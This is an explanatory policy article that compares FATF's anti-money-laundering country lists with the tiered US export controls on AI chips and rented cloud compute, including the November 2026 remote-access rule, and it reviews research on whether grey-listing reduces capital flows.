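# What anti-money-laundering country listing teaches about tiered access to frontier compute

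## How do money-laundering country lists work?

Governments now ration the advanced chips and rented computing power that companies need to build artificial intelligence, partly by sorting countries and customers into tiers. Finance has used a similar approach since 2000. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes lists of countries whose controls fall short, and banks consider those lists when deciding whom to serve. This system has a record of about 25 years, while the rules on computing power are only a few years old. Economists and political scientists have used that record to study whether listing changes what countries do, who bears the burden, and how people restricted by a listing still get financial services. How far their findings apply to computing power depends on how similar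 payments and chips are.

### FATF and its evaluations

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through transactions until they look like honest income. A gang might record its cash as takings at a restaurant it owns, send the "profits" to a company abroad whose owner is not listed in any register, and then lend the money back to itself to buy flats. Each step needs a bank, lawyer or estate agent that does not check where the money came from, or a country that does not make them check. Terrorist financing differs in that the money may be honestly earned and only its purpose criminal, but governments rely on much the same checks to catch it. The argument for a common standard is that launderers can send money wherever the checks are weakest, so one lax country undoes some of the work of its stricter neighbours.

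The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded FATF in 1989, as Lagarda and Verastegui recount in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. It now has 40 members, which make decisions by consensus in a plenary, according to FATF's (2025) guide to the listing process. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, and by the count in FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, over 200 countries and territories have committed to them. FATF can inspect countries and publish what it finds, but it cannot raid a bank or fine a government.

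The inspection is a peer review called a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other governments examine a country. Under the procedures in FATF (2024), the country and FATF's staff agree on the schedule at least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the report. Seven months before the visit, the country hands in an account of its laws, and FATF invites other governments to describe how helpful the country has been when asked for evidence. Around four months before the visit, the country sends proof of results, such as statistics and case studies. The assessors then spend roughly 13 to 16 working days there, nine or ten of them in meetings. They can talk to banks and other businesses without a government official in the room. Afterwards they write a report with ratings, which goes to the plenary.

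The report gives two kinds of score. Technical compliance measures whether the required laws and institutions exist, and assessors rate it for each FATF standard on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness measures whether the system produces results, and assessors rate it from low to high on 11 outcomes. A country that requires every company to register its true owner can score well on technical compliance, but if the register is full of false names, it should score badly on effectiveness. When FATF (2025) adopted the first two reports of the current round, on Belgium and Malaysia, it said the new assessments place more emphasis on results. Evaluations are also more frequent now, with a six-year cycle instead of the roughly ten years that earlier rounds took.

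### From evaluation to removal: the case of Bulgaria

By default, a country reports on its progress about three years after its evaluation. Countries with poor enough scores instead go to a FATF working group, the International Co-operation Review Group, and have a real chance of being put on the grey list. Bulgaria went through this whole process. It started under an older edition of the procedures, but the main steps were the same as those FATF describes today.

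MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional counterpart to FATF, adopted Bulgaria's evaluation in May 2022. A country in this position normally gets a one-year observation period to fix its system before FATF names it publicly. If it doesn't fix enough, as Bulgaria didn't, a regional panel called a Joint Group draws up an action plan in consultation with the government, and FATF asks for a high-level political commitment to the plan. Bulgaria made that commitment in October 2023, and FATF added it to the grey list the same month in *Increased monitoring October 2023* (2023).

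A country gets onto the grey list by committing to reforms. The list is formally a register of governments that are cooperating with FATF, though they work hard to leave it. If a government refuses to commit, or commits and then does too little, FATF can issue a separate statement asking its members to have their banks apply extra checks to that country. If this changes nothing, FATF can call for countermeasures. These statements make up the black list.

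Bulgaria spent the next two and a half years reporting progress. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) listed four items of its plan as still open in June 2025, including prosecuting laundering linked to high-level corruption and organised crime, closing gaps in the sanctions against people who finance weapons of mass destruction, and monitoring charities that terrorists might abuse. A year later, FATF judged the plan substantially complete. FATF's *grey list* (2026), published on 19 June 2026, set out ten reforms. Some corrected laws, while others were administrative, such as supervising currency exchanges and postal money operators, keeping the register of company owners accurate, and finishing an automated system that sorts banks' reports of suspicious transactions by priority.

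Under FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country leaves the list only after it has dealt with all or nearly all of its plan and then received an on-site visit. A team of at least five people normally spends two days meeting the authorities, private firms and a minister or someone of similar rank. The original evaluation takes about three weeks, but this visit is narrower because the team only has to confirm that the promised reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them up. FATF removed Bulgaria on 30 October 2026, three years after listing it and almost four and a half years after the evaluation.

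Other countries have moved faster, and some have hardly moved. Monaco, which left on the same day, had spent 28 months on the list, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had spent four years. Haiti, on the list since June 2021, and Cameroon, on it since June 2023, have missed every deadline in their plans. In June 2026 FATF noted the continued progress of both and encouraged them to keep going, so a missed deadline does not automatically move a country from the grey list to the black list.

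### The lists since 2000

FATF's first list, published in 2000, was blunter than the present ones, openly accusing the places on it of being "non-cooperative countries and territories". *1999 OECD blacklisting to FATF black/greylisting in 2022*, a history by the consultancy Comsure, counts 15 names on that list, which FATF kept until 2006. The present system grew out of a request by the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, for a more analytical way to identify deficient countries. doc.surf's *Financial Action Task Force blacklist* dates the change to 2008.

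By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112 of them, and 85 of those had made the required reforms and left the process. These are FATF's own figures, which SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, reproduces in *"Black and grey" lists*. They count reforms that satisfied FATF and don't show whether less dirty money moved as a result.

FATF changed its grey list at all three plenaries in 2026. In February it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026). On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and the summary in *International cooperation* (2026), from Finland's financial supervisor FIN-FSA, shows no additions. That leaves 18 of the 22 jurisdictions on the June list, published as FATF's *Jurisdictions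 under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

| List | Countries after 30 October 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Virgin Islands (UK), Yemen | Take the findings into account when analysing risk |
| Black list, extra checks | Myanmar | Apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk |
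| Black list, countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Apply countermeasures |

FATF calls for severe countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. It wants countries to end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks, close any branches those banks have abroad, and limit dealings with North Korean persons. For Iran, its examples include refusing to let Iranian banks open branches. Iran has left most of its 2016 action plan undone. It has ratified two United Nations conventions that FATF cares about, but with reservations that FATF considers too broad. FATF's formal treatment of Myanmar is milder, although in October it sharpened its language about the fraud and scam operations based there. Vietnam may face further action. FATF expressed significant concern at its slow progress and said it would consider "next steps" if there was no tangible improvement by the next plenary.

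### Why a grey listing works through banks

Grey-listing imposes no formal restriction on anyone's transactions. In its June statement, FATF only encouraged governments to weigh its information on grey-listed countries. It did not ask for enhanced due diligence (extra checks) on those countries, and it pointed out that its standards do not envisage cutting off entire classes of customers.

National regulators mostly repeat this in similar words. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to include the grey list in their risk assessments, while repeating that FATF has not called for extra checks. A notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, reprinted as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), tells American institutions to consider FATF's position when they review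 their policies.

The European Union is an important exception. It keeps its own high-risk list, and the European Commission has added grey-listed countries to it for increased scrutiny, including Monaco, Kenya, Laos and Venezuela, according to The Brussels Times' *Money laundering*. A bank in Paris may therefore have a legal duty to look more closely at a Kenyan payment, even though FATF did not ask it to. Apart from such rules, any effect of the grey list has to come from banks' and investors' own decisions.

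Banks have reason to react when a country is listed, because a customer's country is one factor in their estimate of risk. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. If the customer is a company, the bank must find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, and may not stop at the name of another company. FATF wants banks to take a risk-based approach, checking more where the risk of money laundering is greater and less where it is smaller, rather than running identical checks on everybody or refusing customers outright.

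The country counts for most where a bank cannot see the customer at all. Few banks have branches all over the world, so to pay someone abroad they use a correspondent bank, a bank that makes and receives cross-border payments on behalf of a bank in another country. Suppose a tea packer in Mombasa owes a manufacturer in Ohio $40,000 for a machine. (The firm and all the figures here are invented.) The payment goes like this:

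1. The tea packer instructs its own bank in Kenya, which has done the KYC checks on it and takes the money from its account.
2. The Kenyan bank keeps a dollar account with a correspondent bank in New York, and sends that bank a message asking it to pay the manufacturer.
3. The New York bank screens the names in the message, takes $40,000 out of the Kenyan bank's account and passes it to the manufacturer's bank in Ohio.

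The New York bank's customer is the Kenyan bank. The New York bank has never dealt with the tea packer, so it relies on checks that someone else made under Kenyan supervision. Kenya has been on the grey list since February 2024, and its action plan includes improving the supervision of financial institutions and the collection of accurate information on beneficial owners. The listing therefore casts doubt on the checks the New York bank relies on. If the bank's software now gives Kenya a higher risk score, the payment may be held even though no rule forbids it, and the manufacturer will have to wait until a compliance officer has seen the invoice and learned who owns the tea firm.

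Suppose the New York bank earns $20 on each of 5,000 payments a year from the Kenyan bank, or $100,000 in total, and checking a payment by hand costs $100. If the software flags one payment in 20, the checks cost $25,000 a year. If it flags one in four after the listing, they cost $125,000, and the account loses money even before counting any fine for letting a bad payment through. The New York bank can charge more, ask the Kenyan bank to do more of the checking, or close the account. Closing it because of the country, without assessing the Kenyan bank itself, is de-risking, which FATF asks banks not to do.

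Lagarda and Verastegui describe much the same mechanism, in which automated risk protocols at the large correspondent banks tighten credit lines and slow payments once a listing is official. The idea that a list gets its force from private banks and investors is called market enforcement. A closed account in New York would also block the dollars that the tea packer's foreign customers send to Kenya. Lagarda and Verastegui measured the clearer effect on incoming money, a fall worth 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP.

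## How do governments ration access to AI chips and cloud computing by country?

Banks may still serve a grey-listed country, but the country rules for AI chips are law, and a company that ships a controlled chip without a licence risks prosecution. Most of these rules are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has rewritten them several times since October 2022. The current version, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is the first to restrict what foreign data centres may rent to Chinese companies.

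### Why compute is a point of control

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Compute is the processing power that does this arithmetic, and frontier training uses it at or near the largest scale yet attempted. US rules of January 2025 put the frontier at 10²⁶ operations, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That is ten times the level CSIS gives for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and today's largest runs probably exceed it.

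An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that people still use as the unit for these comparisons, can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If a large cluster achieves 40 percent of that in practice, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. A cluster of that size fills a large building and draws tens of megawatts, so it is hard to hide and harder to smuggle all at once. The other ingredients of a model, training data and algorithms, are much easier to move because they are files that someone can carry across a border on a laptop.

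Chip supply is also concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made with American technology, even if they never enter the country. The November 2026 rule keeps that claim worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singaporean reseller shipping Taiwanese-made chips to Thailand therefore has to follow American law.

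BIS uses a common unit, total processing performance (TPP), to write limits that apply to every chip. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does half as many 16-bit operations per second, so the result is the same. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a limit in TPP allows fewer than half as many B200s as H100s. TPP doesn't account for memory, so Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better for many AI tasks.

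### Buying a chip and renting its use

A company can get compute without owning any chips by renting time on a cloud provider's machines, an arrangement called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). A firm in Shanghai might open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, upload its code and data, train a model there for three months and download the result. Export controls developed around goods that cross borders, but in this case the chips stay in Malaysia and only the model file reaches China.

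BIS long accepted this reasoning. It concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not count it as an export when a foreigner ran a program on an American server, as long as the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

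This position has some merit, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, while a chip seller cannot recall a chip from Shanghai. But the customer's main product is the trained model, and closing the account does not recover a model that has already been downloaded. For training, renting chips for a few months therefore provides most of the benefit of owning them.

The gap grew as BIS tightened the rules on the chips themselves. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group) is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*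 (2026) reports that it has more than 20 members, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the licence by buying chips through a Singaporean subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent them from a local data centre.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, then relaxed it by tier. It also controlled the export of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for some advanced closed models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

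The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. A licence exception let chips go to these 18 without individual approval, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. All other countries fell in between, including some close US partners, such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore.

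For each middle-tier country, BIS set a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders were one of two kinds of purchase that did not count towards this ceiling. A company could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, so universities and ordinary businesses did not have to wait for one.

The second was a validated end user, a data centre operator that BIS vetted in advance and that could then import chips without a licence for each shipment. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply for "universal" status, a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. Other operators could apply for "national" status one country at a time, with a limit for each company that rose to about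 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

To grant this status, BIS required an operator to have a credible plan or a track record for physical, cyber and personnel security, for obeying US export law and for respecting human rights. The operator, its parents and its subsidiaries also had to be free of ties to military and intelligence users. BIS sought assurances from the host government as well, so an operator with good security could still fail because of where it wanted to build. These conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy.

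CSIS interprets the ceilings as an admission by BIS that it could not police every data centre. Limiting surplus chips in the middle tier would leave fewer to leak to China, and the largest clusters would be run by operators whom BIS could audit. According to CSIS, the stated aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Companies there could qualify for more chips by cutting supply-chain ties with China and meeting strict standards, but they could not reach the top tier.

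A country on FATF's grey list knows what it must fix to get off the list. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, a country was in the middle tier because BIS had not named it as one of 18 favoured countries. Poland, for example, was in the middle tier although it had not failed an inspection, and it had no action plan to complete. Morrison Foerster recounts that the rule drew protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

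### Policy from May 2025 to the autumn of 2026

In May 2025, the month companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half. In the meantime the old text stayed in the regulations, and exporters had to work out which parts still applied. It was unclear, for example, whether BIS still enforced the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which the Diffusion Rule had restated. BIS did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and so survived its suspension.

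The US meanwhile loosened its policy on direct sales to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s and similar chips to approved customers there, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS put this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant showed a strong reason for approval. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The B200 is well over the TPP limit, but the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 by the usual calculation, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above it.

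To get this easier review, exporters must certify that American customers have sufficient supply, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and show that they have safeguards covering know-your-customer checks and remote access, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for this testing, and Covington expected them to incur a 25 percent tariff on entry.

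In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, although it could still rent the chips in Kuala Lumpur without a licence.

The Commerce Department was drafting a new licensing system for the rest of the world. Under the draft that became public in early March 2026, countries wanting more than 200,000 advanced chips might have had to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees, according to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*. The heaviest demands would have depended on the size of the purchase. The department withdrew the draft that month.

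Congress was working on the rental gap separately. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told Congress that China could use the cloud to sidestep the controls on physical chips. The bill has passed the House, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported in November, but it is not law. Senators' proposals include letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China and having the Commerce Department track where chips end up. A statute would still matter now that BIS has acted, because an agency can undo its own rule much more easily than an act of Congress.

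### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies before the public has had a chance to comment. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this form for emergencies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the terms.

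The authorship is unusual. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. (Diversion means moving controlled chips, or the computing power they give, to a user or place that the licence does not allow.)

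#### Data centres that serve Chinese groups

BIS tied the new control to the export of the chip and what the data centre will do with it, rather than simply declaring that renting out a chip is an export. A company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, or to pass it on abroad, if it knows the chip is going to a data centre in any foreign country that will provide more than 12 million TPP of compute to groups headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States seems to fall outside the new control, since nobody has exported those chips.

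In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This resembles a bank's search for a beneficial owner and raises the same practical problem of how a provider can find out who ultimately owns or controls a company.

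A hypothetical operator in Johor, Malaysia, owns 2,000 H100s, which it bought two years ago for European customers.

1. It rents 500 of them to a company from Shenzhen. That is 7.9 million TPP, so it needs no licence under this provision.
2. The customer asks for 300 more, which would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP. Now the operator itself needs a licence, even though the chips are already in its building and will stay there. The control covers changes of use after the original export, and it applies to whoever has the chips, including someone who had no part in that export.
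3. The operator offers the extra 300 from a second site in Indonesia instead. If the two sites share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, they are "linked data centres" and their TPP counts together, so the operator still needs a licence.
4. The customer signs the new contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. This makes no difference, because the ultimate parent is still in Shenzhen.

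Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether BIS might add them together, and to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. They see the threshold and the method for combining sites as two of the main points for companies to raise in their comments. They also warn that the usual *de minimis* exemption, under which a foreign product with only a small share of American content can escape US control, does not apply here, so building the chips into a foreign-made server does not free them from control.

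BIS will review applications case by case, so it is unclear how many it will grant. It has exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption spares Chinese retail and video companies much disruption, but it also looks like the hardest part of the rule to check. A recommender system can run on the same H100s that train a language model, and a cloud provider would have to know what its customer's software is doing to tell the two apart.

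Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, they "face future export restrictions". These restrictions seem to concern future chip shipments more than the chips the data centres already have. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable", which suggests that the 90-day provision could be disputed.

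#### Licences for five more countries

The second main change covers chip sales, whether or not anyone in China is involved. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

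Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided that the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply to BIS first. A Japanese or French company also has to apply, although its home country was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. The exclusion covers only the five-country licence. The American company would still need a licence to import chips if it planned to use them to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese group.

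BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could add individual companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. These threats give a government in the region a reason to police its own data centres, much as the prospect of an anti-money-laundering listing gives a finance ministry a reason to supervise its banks.

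#### Chip manufacture and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A smaller part of the rule covers factories. A chip manufacturer or packager handling an advanced design from a company that BIS has not approved must presume that the product is a controlled data centre chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now reduced the ways to do so when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. Without this change, a Chinese group might have used a design firm in one of those countries to order chips from a foreign factory.

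The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for development and production. The basic licence requirement for chips once again covers Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), plus the five new countries. D:4 includes Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Poland and Switzerland no longer face a possible ceiling on chip imports.

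The comment period was still open in early December 2026, but companies had already begun to adjust. On 24 November, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia had advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, including Megaspeed. A day later, Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers and that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 were falling. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reported that in early December the data centre company DayOne was ending its contracts with a Megaspeed unit that had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia, and that other owners were looking harder at similar tenants. The blacklisting and the new rule came in the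 same month, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to these changes.

### How the tiers compare with FATF's

FATF's tiers match the American ones only loosely. Iran and North Korea are at the bottom of both systems. But China, the main target of the chip rules, is a FATF member and on neither of its lists, and none of the five countries that now need chip licences is on the grey list. FATF sorts countries by how well they control illicit finance, whereas BIS sorts them by whether they are adversaries and whether chips might pass through them to one. BIS also applies a company's nationality to its foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris counts as Chinese when it needs a chip licence. FATF's listing of Kenya does not extend to Kenyan companies' subsidiaries abroad.

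| FATF | AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced) | US rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On neither list: no special treatment | 18 allies and partners: chips without individual licences | Most countries outside groups D:1, D:4 and D:5: no licence based on destination alone |
| Grey list: other countries weigh FATF's findings, with no formal restriction | Most of the world: national ceilings, with exceptions for small orders and validated end users | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil: licence for advanced chips, unless the user is US-headquartered and the exporter files reports |
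| Black list: extra checks or countermeasures | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau: licence, normally refused | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau: licence, with case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China and Macau |
| No equivalent: the lists name countries only | Companies with a parent in the bottom tier: licence to buy chips anywhere | The same, plus a licence for foreign data centres that provide such groups with more than 12 million TPP |

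## Does listing a country reduce the money that reaches it?

A grey listing reduces the money reaching a country only if banks and investors choose to react to it. Estimates from about two decades of research range from no effect to a fall in capital inflows worth 7.6 percent of GDP. A listing most likely causes a moderate fall, mostly in emerging economies, though the estimated size depends heavily on what researchers measure and how.

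The political scientist Julia Morse named the market-enforcement theory and published its best-known test in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). As Kida and Paetzold summarise the theory in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), investors use the list as a shortcut for judging the risk of doing business with a country, and they move money away from listed countries. The loss of money, or the fear of losing it, then leads the government to reform.

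Listing can reduce the money that reaches a country in several ways, which *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) collects from earlier work. Depositors and lenders may withdraw money they already have there. Lenders may instead keep their existing loans in place but decline to make new ones, or correspondent banks may close accounts and delay payments. A statistic that captures one of these effects can miss another. For example, if a foreign bank keeps its old loans but refuses new ones, total lending to the country barely changes at first, even though a local firm that needs credit this month cannot get it.

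Listing might even attract money, because some bank customers want secrecy and can use a public list of places with weak controls to find it. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016), in *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows*, call this the "stigma paradox" and the expected fall in money the "stigma effect". A third possibility is "stigma neutrality", in which listing makes no difference because banks decide on other grounds.

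### Why the effect is hard to measure

FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, and countries with weak controls often have other problems that put investors off. Greece joined the list in February 2010, just as its debt crisis was driving lenders away. Anyone who compared Greece with Germany that year would mistake much of the debt crisis's effect for an effect of listing. According to the dates in Kida and Paetzold's appendix, more than 20 countries joined the list that same month, when global capital flows were still recovering from the financial crisis.

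Banks can also react before a country is listed. Bulgaria's public evaluation came out 17 months before its listing. In an invented example, banks cut their lending to a country by $60 million after a poor evaluation and by another $40 million when FATF publishes the list. A researcher who compares the month before the listing with the month after will find a loss of only $40 million. Starting the comparison two years earlier would capture the full $100 million, but it would also include the effects of any elections, droughts and interest rate rises in between.

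### The early blacklist

The first studies dealt mainly with the list that FATF kept from 2000 to 2006. In *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009), Robert Kudrle used statistics from the Bank for International Settlements to track 38 tax havens' shares of offshore banking from 2000 to 2007. He found that listing had little systematic effect. According to Balakina and colleagues, his results included falls, rises and no change, depending on the place and the year.

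Balakina and colleagues measured the yearly growth in foreign banks' claims on 126 countries from 1996 to 2014, and they too found no general stigma effect. According to Kida and Paetzold's summary, when the study separated inflows from outflows, money leaving a country grew by about 23 percent a year while the country was on the list, but money coming in did not change significantly.

Annual data are poorly suited to this question because a short dip can largely disappear in a yearly total, and Kida and Paetzold later found that inflows drop sharply around a listing and then recover in a V shape. Tax havens are also unusual, since some of their customers come for the secrecy that FATF objects to.

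Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, did find harm from the same early list, using a different measure, GDP per person. For each listed country, Nershi built a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of similar countries chosen to resemble it before the listing, and compared the two over the following decade. One third of the countries ended up with lower GDP per person than their twins. The poorer countries were almost unaffected, while richer ones with large service sectors lost more. GDP depends on much besides foreign money, and over ten years a country can diverge from its twin for unrelated reasons. Still, the result suggests that an average across all listed countries can hide damage to a few.

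### Payments and bank liabilities

Payment records show more directly what banks do. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses monthly counts of cross-border payments from SWIFT, the network over which banks send each other payment instructions. The data cover every country connected to the network between 2004 and 2014. After a country was grey-listed, the number of payments it received from other countries fell by 7 to 10 percent. The number it sent showed no consistent change.

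The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain why outgoing payments did not fall. A correspondent bank in New York that distrusts a Kenyan bank's anti-money-laundering checks should slow that bank's payments in both directions. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), who also study both directions, suggest that foreign banks find it easier to refuse new incoming business than to unwind existing commitments. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

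Collin and colleagues also measured the number of payments, not their total value. If companies responded to extra paperwork by sending one payment of $100,000 instead of ten of $10,000, the count would fall by 90 percent but the country would receive the same amount. The researchers found only limited evidence of an effect on trade or other flows, so part of the fall may come from companies combining payments.

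Morse measured the stock of money instead, using quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities. These are roughly what a country's banks owe to foreigners, including deposits and loans. Morse found that they were about 16 percent lower while a country was on the list, although the coefficient (−0.157 on a logarithmic scale) converts to 14.5 percent. For some years this was the strongest evidence for market enforcement.

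Case-Ruchala and Nance reran Morse's analysis and found that most of the listed countries had dropped out of it. Morse's model controlled for seven other economic variables, such as inflation and public debt, and the software discarded any quarter missing even one of them. Only 10 of the 47 listed countries in the data remained, and the number of observations fell from 3,288 to 656. Some of the 10 had so many gaps that none of their unlisted quarters remained to compare with their listed ones.

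Case-Ruchala and Nance then tested whether the missing countries mattered. They first removed the control variables but kept the same 656 observations. The result barely moved, at −0.148, so the controls had little effect on the estimate in that sample. Without the controls, they could bring back all 47 listed countries, for 2,680 observations, and the estimate shrank to −0.029. That is a fall of about 3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

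The fuller data rule out a typical fall of 15 percent but not a small one, because the standard error of 0.019 gives a 95 percent range from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no effect on foreign investment in a country's shares and bonds, but that estimate is much less precise. The same calculation gives a range from a fall of 25 percent to a rise of 17 percent, so it is weak evidence about whether investors react.

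The researchers' interviews gave them another reason to doubt that listing a country reduces the money that reaches it. Compliance staff described screening customers against many lists, using software that shows who owns a company and whom the owners do business with. A warning about a whole country is crude by comparison. Officials nevertheless remain convinced that country listing does financial harm. A German finance ministry official answered "It's simply believed" when the researchers asked for an example of such harm.

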